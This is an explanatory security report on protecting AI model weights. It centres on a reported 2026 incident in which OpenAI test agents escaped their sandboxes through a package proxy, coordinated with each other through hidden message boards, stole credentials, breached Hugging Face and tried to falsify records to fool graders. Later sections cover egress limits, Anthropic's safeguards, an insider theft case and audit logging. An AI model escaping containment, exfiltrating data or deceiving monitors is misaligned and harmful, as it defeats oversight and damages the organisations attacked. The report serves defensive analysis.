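$D(s)$ is the set of destinations the network rules allow $s$ to contact, and $X(s)$ is the set of services that $s$ can contact and misuse. For the ExploitGym sandboxes, $D(s)$ was meant to contain little besides Artifactory. But Artifactory could contact the internet, so one flaw in it added the internet to $E(s)$.

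Agents first got out this way on 26 May, during training runs before the July tests. They also used Artifactory to communicate. Many sandboxes shared one login, so an agent could leave a file where others would find it. On 12 May, one left a note asking for a missing file. Such notes grew into a message board where agents in separate runs exchanged techniques and stolen credentials.

By 4 July, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaws it knew about. An agent was back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt version came online, and others soon restarted the message board by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI had repaired the proxy but kept its outside connection, and agents eventually exploited at least four flaws in the proxy.

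On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked direct connections after the sandbox failed, but they made an exception for packages, and the agent used it to get out through Artifactory.

OpenAI (2026) gave a different order of events in its first statement, on 21 July. It said the models had moved through its research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. The August report dates the most serious movement to 19 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, and says it did not contribute to that intrusion. The later account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

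On 19 July, agents in one test run used cloud credentials they had obtained to read 956 secrets, such as keys and access tokens, from the service where OpenAI stored them. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster and created new entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. They could not have created these entry points with credentials that lacked permission to change the network. In a separate run, agents used a recently published operating-system flaw to take over the machine running Artifactory. Patching the flaw promptly might have blocked that takeover.

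### Inside Hugging Face

The agents first broke into a customer's test application on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. Modal said its own platform was not breached, so the agents stayed inside that customer's part of it. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset, all with permission to upload files.

Hugging Face's servers process datasets users upload, so they regularly open files from strangers. On 11 July, agents uploaded a file that caused a server to return its passwords and keys. About 11.5 hours later, they were running commands on one of these servers. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator or similar access in several clusters.

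| Boundary at Hugging Face | What it should have stopped | Result | What would have narrowed the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tokens | Strangers acting as other users | Failed: 14 working tokens were public | Tokens that expire, and scans for leaked ones |
| Dataset servers | Uploaded files reading secrets or running code | Failed on 41 servers | Opening files in a sandbox that holds no keys |
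| Host machine | A program taking over the machine it runs on | Failed on at least one machine | Fewer permissions for each program |
| Separate clusters | An intruder in one cluster entering another | Failed: stolen credentials opened others | Separate, short-lived credentials for each cluster |
| Private company network | Outside machines reaching internal systems | Failed: agents enrolled an outside machine with a stolen key | Checking the device as well as the key |
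| Code release | Unapproved changes reaching users | Held: the agents' change never went into production | No change needed on this evidence |

Narrow permissions did work in one case. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and tried to use them to read the wider cluster's secrets, but the cluster denied the request. Elsewhere, agents got broader credentials and could go further.

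*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the company's list of weaknesses: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Hugging Face says a capable human could have exploited the same flaws. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes only the speed and autonomy as new.

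Agents stole a signing key from Hugging Face, and later another from OpenAI's Artifactory, and used them to make new credentials. Short-lived credentials give little protection against an attacker who can issue replacements, so signing keys belong in a hardware security module, as do the key-encryption keys for a weight file.

### What the agents took

Neither company reported that agents had copied model weights or training data. The assets they did report were:

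- **Test material.** Agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, a related cybersecurity test, including one of 731 MB and one of 16 MB. OpenAI's first statement said they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.
- **Credentials.** These opened cloud accounts, databases, the company's private network, its code repositories and its messaging system.
- **Source code.** Agents downloaded four private Hugging Face repositories.
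- **Customer records.** Agents read technical data about searches on the dataset server.

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets. Two published quotations from its timeline describe these datasets differently. skybrian quotes it as saying that they held challenge solutions, while *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it as saying only that their names and files suggested a connection to the tests.

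The figure of five covers only customer content. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, also reports access to a limited set of internal datasets but does not say what they contained. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

One agent encrypted the private 16 MB file, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Agents also sent commands to the compromised servers through a public dataset, which the servers checked every five seconds. A firewall that allowed ordinary traffic to Hugging Face would have let through both the uploads and the commands.

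### What the monitoring noticed

Both companies had monitoring that picked up parts of the activity, and OpenAI had several chances to act before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What monitoring or staff noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
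| 27 June | An OpenAI alert showed agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the Artifactory outage, and staff found an intruder's account with administrator rights | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face linked suspicious signals across its systems | It removed the intruder and announced the breach on 16 July |
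| 19 July | An OpenAI alert showed unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The June alert is the clearest missed opportunity. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, staff correctly identified the source of the scanning and found that agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems. They let the test continue, and better logging would not have corrected that decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

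The delay in responding to the alert on 19 July also mattered. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents began reading the 956 secrets at 14:43, and others had taken over the machine running Artifactory by 15:59, but staff did not start stopping the tests until 17:37. Automatically suspending the test until someone had investigated could have prevented much of this. It would sometimes have interrupted legitimate research, but accepting false alarms is reasonable in a test designed to produce attacks.

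Hugging Face detected the intruder partly with a language model that sorts security alerts, and in its first disclosure the company credited this system with connecting the signals that revealed the compromise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later account, says that nobody raised the alerts to the right severity and that the signals were not connected during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the company connected the signals late. The intrusion ran from Saturday to Monday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

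OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in Hugging Face's announcement, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating the alert from the day before, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence. The companies identified the attacker only after they compared their records.

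OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings has had limited outside checking. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, for an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they were to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alert of 27 June and the events of 19 July.

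### Rebuilding the attack from logs

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. The passages Schneier quotes cover about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company sorted into about 6,280 clusters. The actions averaged one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. At 30 seconds per action, a person would need almost 150 hours to read them all.

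While stopping the attack, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from the compromised application at Modal. It then matched the commands in those logs with records from its dataset servers and other systems. When its records showed that a server had sent out a file, the company could use the agents' logs to find the command that had caused it.

This was partly luck, because a thief who erased the outside machine, or used one that Hugging Face could not reach, would have left only the company's side of the record. The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover. A developer investigating a weight theft should not expect to find the thief's notes, so its own logs need enough detail to trace a request from the first compromised machine to the weight file.

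The agents had encrypted and split up many of their commands, and most of their actions achieved nothing. Hugging Face used AI models to decode the commands, work out the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from distractions. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models through their APIs. The work involved submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's, and noze names Claude Opus and Fable. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

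This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. This advice is especially relevant to AI developers, whose logs might contain credentials for their model weights. Hugging Face also says it does not oppose safety measures on commercial models.

At OpenAI, agents sometimes tried to erase or falsify records of their own work to fool the test's grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors saw. But the agents had access to its monitoring credentials, which shows why those records should be kept where the systems they cover can't reach them.

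### What the companies changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on which programs may start in its clusters.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes. High-risk jobs must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly. OpenAI also says it is preventing jobs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, and is adding detection for unusually large transfers.

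OpenAI also wants staff to respond faster. It is expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI improved its techniques with hindsight from this incident.

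By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job using the research model's family, but on 29 July it shut down another checkpoint that had been receiving little traffic. It also moved the copies of the model's weights to restricted storage, removed them from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. It did this to stop anyone running the model, not in response to theft. The late discovery of the checkpoint illustrates why RAND wants developers to know where every copy of their weights is before they try to protect them.

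### The same weakness in the five-zone layout

The five-zone layout for the example model has a path like the one through Artifactory. Training jobs can contact data preparation, which can contact listed outside sources. A malicious training job that took over a data-preparation server could therefore reach those sources, even though the training zone has no internet connection. If one of the sources accepted uploads from anyone, the job could try to send the weights there.

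The developer could remove that path by using two machines. A collector with an outside connection would download data and packages, then copy them to an internal server that cannot open connections of its own. A job that took over the internal server could still corrupt packages or leave messages for other jobs, but it could not use the server to reach the internet. Researchers would, however, have to wait for anything the collector had not already fetched.

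The intrusion does not show that the agents could have stolen weights from a well-protected store. They were looking for test answers, and OpenAI's report mentions no attempt to copy weights and does not describe how the company stored them. The sandboxes had been set up to make installing software easy, whereas RAND's SL3 would require a second independent layer behind a service like Artifactory and would not let ordinary research jobs read the weight file.

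The 956 secrets are a better reason for concern. OpenAI does not say that any of them gave access to weights. But if a developer keeps the credentials for its weights in a general secrets store, that store is as dangerous as the passwords in Microsoft's exposed backups.

An intruder would also have to move far more data than these agents are known to have taken. The largest file whose size OpenAI reports is 731 MB, less than 0.04% of the example model's 2 TB. A package proxy normally sends small requests and receives large files, so 2 TB going out should be easy to notice if someone is measuring outbound traffic.

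## Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

A 2 TB model is much larger than what a chatbot normally sends out. A 500-word page takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the model is as large as about 670 million pages of answers. An egress limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Customers can still get their pages, but an intruder who has taken over one of those machines needs a long time to get the weights out.

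### What Anthropic deployed in May 2025

Anthropic announced its first egress limits when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it had promised stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Anthropic's ASL levels do not correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL5.

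Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Many of the main ones follow practices that other security-conscious companies already use. The egress limits were the exception. Anthropic called them experimental and "preliminary" and gave no figure for them. They are not in the October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates.

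Anthropic hopes to lower the limits until even a thief with deep access to its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also says setting limits forced it to work out which data were leaving its systems and why, which made suspicious traffic easier to detect.

Anthropic also introduced dual authorisation, which it calls two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to approve each request, and the access expires automatically. One stolen account is therefore less likely to expose the weights. But inference servers load weights without an employee asking each time, so an intruder who takes over a server may not need approval. An egress limit is useful because it still applies to those servers.

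Other controls guard access to the weights. Staff computers run only approved software. Engineers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code, and some changes need extra reviewers. A central system collects security logs and raises alerts, and decoys help reveal intruders. Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees working in security and related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

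Egress limits also need exceptions. A new group of inference servers needs a full copy of the weights, and at 10 GB a day the example model would take 200 days to transfer. The developer therefore needs a faster route for approved copies, and an intruder who can use that route can avoid the limit. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its remaining work.

### How much time a limit buys

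Suppose a thief has a copy of size $S$ and can send out $r$ bytes a day, and the developer has a fixed chance $p$ of noticing the theft each day. The time needed and the chance of finishing unnoticed are:

$$T = \frac{S}{r}, \qquad P(\text{unnoticed}) = (1-p)^T$$

Brown and colleagues use the same detection formula, and count a theft as a failure if the developer notices it before the last of the data has left. With a limit of 10 GB a day, the example model gives these results:

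| Copy of the example model | Size | Days needed | Unnoticed, if $p$ = 1% | Unnoticed, if $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 TB | 200 | 13% | Practically 0% |
| Rounded to four bits per weight | 500 GB | 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| Shrunk sixteenfold | 125 GB | 12.5 | 88% | 27% |

Brown and colleagues reported shrinking a model of 1.5 billion parameters sixteenfold, although their figure of 1.15 bits per parameter is closer to fourteenfold. If a thief could shrink the example model as much, the theft would probably go unnoticed under a limit that would probably have exposed theft of the original. To bring the thief's chance of going unnoticed back to 13%, the developer would have to cut the limit to 625 MB a day or raise the daily chance of detection to about 15%.

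Small reductions in the limit compound because the thief's daily chance of going unnoticed is raised to the power of the number of days the theft takes. Halving the limit doubles the number of days, which squares the overall chance and lowers it from 88% to 78%. Halving the limit again lowers it to 61%.

The least reliable number here is $p$. The formula treats each day as an independent chance to catch the thief, but if the monitoring software has no rule that would recognise the traffic, it is no more likely to catch the thief in 200 days than in one. Staff also have to act on what they notice. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026, and they might not have used the extra time that an egress limit would have given them.

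Slowing a theft has some value even if nobody notices it, because models go out of date. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish between leaks that finish before anyone can respond, leaks that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. At 10 GB a day, the original file probably belongs in the slowest group, but the shrunken copy would take 12.5 days, which puts it in the middle group.

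### When a day's answers are larger than the model

The limit of 10 GB a day works only if customers need less output than that. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so a service that produces a billion tokens a day sends out about 4 GB. One that produces a trillion sends out about 4 TB, twice the size of the example model.

A single limit on all of that larger service's outgoing data would have to be above 4 TB a day. If the developer allowed 10% more than customers needed, a thief could use the spare 400 GB a day to take the original file in five days, or the shrunken copy in seven and a half hours, without blocking any customer's answers.

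The developer therefore has to put a separate limit on each group of servers that holds a copy of the model. Suppose 1,000 groups share the trillion tokens equally. Each would need to send 4 GB a day and might have a limit of 5 GB. An intruder who controlled one group and used only the spare 1 GB a day would need 2,000 days to take the original file and 125 days to take the shrunken copy.

This protection disappears if the intruder can spread to other groups. An intruder who controls all 1,000 groups could send a different thousandth of the model from each. Each group would send 2 GB, which takes two days, or three hours if the intruder shrinks the model first. Rinberg and colleagues give a similar example with 10,000 servers.

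Limits on server groups therefore depend on the kind of segmentation that failed at Hugging Face, where credentials stolen from one cluster gave access to others. Even with better segmentation, an intruder who gets into one group through a software flaw may be able to get into all of them the same way, because they probably run the same software. Someone also has to watch the total outgoing traffic, since a small rise from every group at once could be a theft that no single group's limit would catch.

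Sound and pictures make the limits much looser. Brown and colleagues consider one usage pattern in which a customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, and another in which the customer also receives an image and half an hour of speech. At 32 kilobits a second, the speech alone would be 7.2 MB, 240 times as much as the text. A developer could keep a tight limit by sending text to separate machines that turn it into speech, but that does not work for a model that generates sound directly.

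### Making room by compressing answers

A developer can also tighten the limit by compressing legitimate answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a small language model can compress a larger model's text.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If the sender and the receiver both run the same small model, the sender can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones, and the receiver can still recover the exact answer. A token with probability $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. By comparison, 4 bytes of ordinary text take up 32 bits.

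For the example model, the server group would compress each answer before sending it through the egress limit. Machines on the other side would need the small model, but not the valuable one, to restore the text before passing it to the customer.

A thief would gain little from the compression. The method is designed for predictable text, and weights that have already been shrunk look nearly random, so it cannot make them much smaller.

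Gzip, a common compression program, reduces most text to about a third of its size. Rinberg and colleagues reduced unaltered answers to 7.3%, and got as low as 3.4% by having a model rewrite the answers more briefly first. For a server group that produces a billion tokens a day, with a limit 25% above what customers need, the effect would be:

| Treatment of answers | Data customers need per day | Limit per day | Days to take the 125 GB copy | Unnoticed, if $p$ = 1% |
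|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 GB | 5 GB | 25 | 78% |
| Gzip | 1.3 GB | 1.65 GB | 76 | 47% |
| Small language model | 292 MB | 365 MB | 342 | 3% |
| Brief rewrite, then small language model | 136 MB | 170 MB | 735 | 0.06% |

These figures are pessimistic for the developer because they assume the thief uses the whole limit. A thief who did that would have to stop answering customers, whose complaints would alert the developer. The figures are optimistic in other ways. The compression ratios come from particular sets of answers, and a developer's real traffic might compress less well. Running the small model for every token also uses computing power at both ends, and customers may not want a model to rewrite their answers, although the researchers found no loss of quality on one coding and one maths benchmark.

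The paper's title refers to a more extreme method. A small model drafts an answer and sends a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the larger model's servers. On problems the small model had failed but the larger one could solve, this recovered 23–72% of the correct answers on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones.

But much of that improvement seems to come from the extra thinking time. On a set of school maths problems, the small model corrected 23% of these failures with the larger model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On AIME, a maths competition, it did better without that help. So sending ten bits is not a substitute for sending the larger model's answer.

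### The dispute over output limits

RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits could work without harming the service. The argument for limits is based on the large size of the weights, while the argument against them is that a thief can shrink the weights and a successful service's output keeps growing.

RAND's own figures support the sceptics. According to Brown and colleagues, RAND noted that developers commonly run models at a half or even a quarter of their original size. Rinberg and colleagues cite RAND as observing that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of the data centres that serve models. If 300 GB flowed out each day, the whole example model could leave in a week.

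A developer might have to give up a lot to meet RAND's SL4 limit, which caps outgoing data, answers included, at 5% of the weights' size a year. For the example model, that is about 274 MB a day, or less than 70 million tokens. The server group above produces a billion tokens a day, almost fifteen times the limit. Compressing unaltered answers would reduce this to 292 MB, which is still slightly too much, so only the brief rewrites would fit.

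A tight limit also leaves little room for growth. With 25% to spare, a group would have to turn customers away if demand rose by more than a quarter, perhaps because a competitor's service had failed. Staff would then want to raise the limit quickly, and an intruder who could fake a request to raise it could get around it. The hardware caps that RAND recommends at SL4 would prevent this, but they would also make a genuine surge in demand harder to handle.

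The sceptics seem right that a single limit for a large service would have to be so high that it would hardly delay a thief. Their doubts seem misplaced for research environments, where people mostly need charts, logs and short samples of text, and would rarely reach a limit of a few gigabytes a day. Limits on individual server groups can work, but only with compression and segmentation, and only if a thief can't shrink a very large model much more than sixteenfold.

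A thief might also stay within the limit by hiding weights in what look like normal answers. The developer can catch this by recomputing a sample of answers on separate machines. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues used this method to cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200.

### The attackers Anthropic left out

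An egress limit only restricts data sent over a network, so it doesn't stop someone who can remove a drive or attach equipment to a server. Its value depends partly on who might do that.

Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard to make its weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level should not add much to what such groups could already do.

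On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the revision as minor. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees with no such access, who counted as basic insiders.

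The change may be larger than it sounds. The employees who could request access are the people best placed to steal the weights, and Anthropic did not publish how many there were. Criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a system that cannot withstand a privileged employee may not withstand a criminal with that employee's login. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is meant to stop both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs.

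However, dual authorisation is aimed at these people, and Anthropic did not remove it. The footnote changed what Anthropic promised to withstand, but may not have changed its actual defences. Still, Anthropic relaxed the standard days before it had to meet it, which invites the suspicion that it would otherwise have failed, and outsiders had no way to check.

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to get physical access to a machine with the weights on it and copy them. Because the ASL-3 standard required protection against corporate espionage teams, Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

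Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud it used. He later told Habryka that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. This is true only if a cloud provider's staff and executives count as Anthropic's insiders. Habryka called this an extreme stretch of the word "insider" and estimated that it would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 most readers would have expected.

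Another Anthropic employee defended the broader meaning because anyone with authorised access is hard to guard against, regardless of who employs them. He also doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and said he would push for clearer wording.

Habryka's argument about the wording is stronger, because the standard lists "internal employees", and few people would take that to include an executive at Amazon. The practical danger looks smaller, since a cloud provider caught stealing from a customer could lose much of its business. Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three providers would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Still, Anthropic cannot rely on an egress limit to stop the company that owns the network it rents, and the physical attacks of 2025 weaken confidential computing as a defense against that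 company too.

### What Anthropic promises in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. For more dangerous models, it now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

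Anthropic's policy includes security roughly at RAND's SL4, a stronger standard than the one from 2025, only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic recommends it for models that could replace rare experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. In the second case, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, because a developer that stopped to meet them might fall behind less careful competitors.

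Anthropic sets out its targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public goals, not firm commitments. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It reasonably withholds some details to avoid helping attackers, but this leaves outsiders unable to judge how hard the list is.

The roadmap also covers two ideas that could strengthen or replace limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's 2025 report described the limits as a step towards keeping weights on isolated networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows its staff, and said it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into the physical security that these environments need.

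The second idea is to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights, and Anthropic has built a prototype that does this on its live service. While building it, the company began signing the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which revealed one rare, harmless error. This shows that the signatures can detect a fault in real traffic, but it is not yet evidence that the system would detect theft.

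In October Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. Owning the buildings would reduce its dependence on the providers that worried Habryka, but Anthropic would become responsible for the guards, technicians and locked racks. Another goal, due by 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage, including by its own staff.

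## The Google trade-secrets case: audit logs and insiders

Limits on outgoing data work for large files, but some valuable model assets are small. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing confidential documents about the computers on which Google trains and runs AI models. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. At 3 kilobytes a page, that is about 6 MB of text, roughly 1/330,000 the size of the example model. The actual files were probably larger, but no practical limit would have stopped them from being copied out.

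As far as the court papers show, Ding took no model weights. The documents he took described Google's TPUs (chips it designs for AI), its GPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors said these documents would have let him skip much of the work of designing such a supercomputer.

### How the documents left Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, so he had permission to read this material. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from internal files into Apple Notes on his Google laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors put the number of confidential files at more than 500 in the department's *Indictment* (2024) and at more than 1,000 a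 year later.

Google already logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and a data loss prevention system monitored some of the traffic leaving its network. Google also combined badge records, login addresses and two-factor authentication records in one database. If an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, software raised an "Impossible Location Signal".

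The PDF method got past the data loss prevention system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The court papers do not explain why. Such systems often recognise a sensitive file by its label or fingerprint, and neither carries over when someone pastes the text into a new file.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google recorded or did |
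|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Uploaded over 1,000 files to a personal account | Logged the activity but did not notice the theft |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second account, from China | Detected this and questioned him by 8 December |
| 4, 6 and 8 December | Had a colleague scan his badge at a Google office | Recorded the scans, and filmed the colleague making them |
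| 8 December | Signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies | Did not yet know about the earlier uploads |
| 14 December | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Did not know |
| 26 December | Resigned | Received his resignation |
| 29 December | | Cut off his access, searched his activity and found the earlier uploads |

Google acted on 29 December because it learned that Ding had presented himself as chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. When it questioned him three weeks earlier, it seems not to have searched the existing records of his older activity, which would probably have exposed the thefts.

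The delay gave Ding time to make another copy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He must therefore have done so after signing the statement that he had destroyed everything.

### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the material.

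Ding's theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported in June that Judge Vince Chhabria had found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company. In August, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge acquitted him of economic espionage because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

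On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the offence. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put the restitution at nearly $190,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the US imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

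### What to record

A log for the example model should cover at least five kinds of event:

| Event | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Key use | Who asked the key service to unlock which data key, and from which machine | Someone opening the weights on an unlisted server |
| File reads | The account or job, the version of the file and how much of it was read | A person reading a whole file when their work needs none of it |
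| Bytes moved | The source, the destination and the running total | A copy leaving, whatever its name or format |
| Permission changes | Who gave whom access to what, and until when | An intruder preparing to read the file |
| Approvals | Who asked, who agreed, the reason, and the exact file and destination | A read that nobody approved |

The log should include refused requests, because an intruder often fails several times before gaining access. A shared request number lets an investigator follow one action through all the systems involved.

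Key use is the easiest of these to review. With the envelope encryption described earlier, loading the model takes about 29,800 reads of encrypted pieces but only one request to unlock its data key, so a person could read through a day's records of key requests but not of reads.

The key log doesn't record every theft, though. An intruder who has taken the data key from a server's memory can decrypt a copied file without contacting the key service again. An intruder who controls an inference server can copy the weights straight from its memory without using the key or reading the file again, so the outgoing network traffic may be the only trace.

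Combining logs of file reads and transfers helps detect theft by insiders. A log of file reads would have shown only that Ding opened documents he had permission to open, and a log of transfers only that PDFs, possibly payslips, went to a personal account. A company has reason to question an engineer who opens chip designs and soon afterwards uploads files to a personal account, even if neither event would be reason enough alone.

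### Keeping the log honest

The developer can stop staff from editing the record of their own actions by giving control of the log to a separate team that has no access to the weights. The systems that hold the weights can add entries to the log but not change them, and should not store any login that controls it.

Write-once storage adds a second barrier by preventing anyone, even an administrator, from altering or deleting an entry before a set date. The developer has to set that date far enough ahead to allow for slow detection. Google found Ding's first upload 19 months after he made it. If Google had kept its records for only 12 months, it would have lost the entries for nearly two-thirds of the upload period.

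Hash chaining makes tampering visible if someone gets past both. Each entry $e_i$ gets a hash $h_i$, computed from the entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

$H$ is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, and the first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Its own hash |
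|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02: an administrator gives Lee permission to read the weights | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 09:05: Lee reads 2 TB | a41c | 7e90 |
| 3 | 11:30: the administrator removes Lee's permission | 7e90 | c2d5 |

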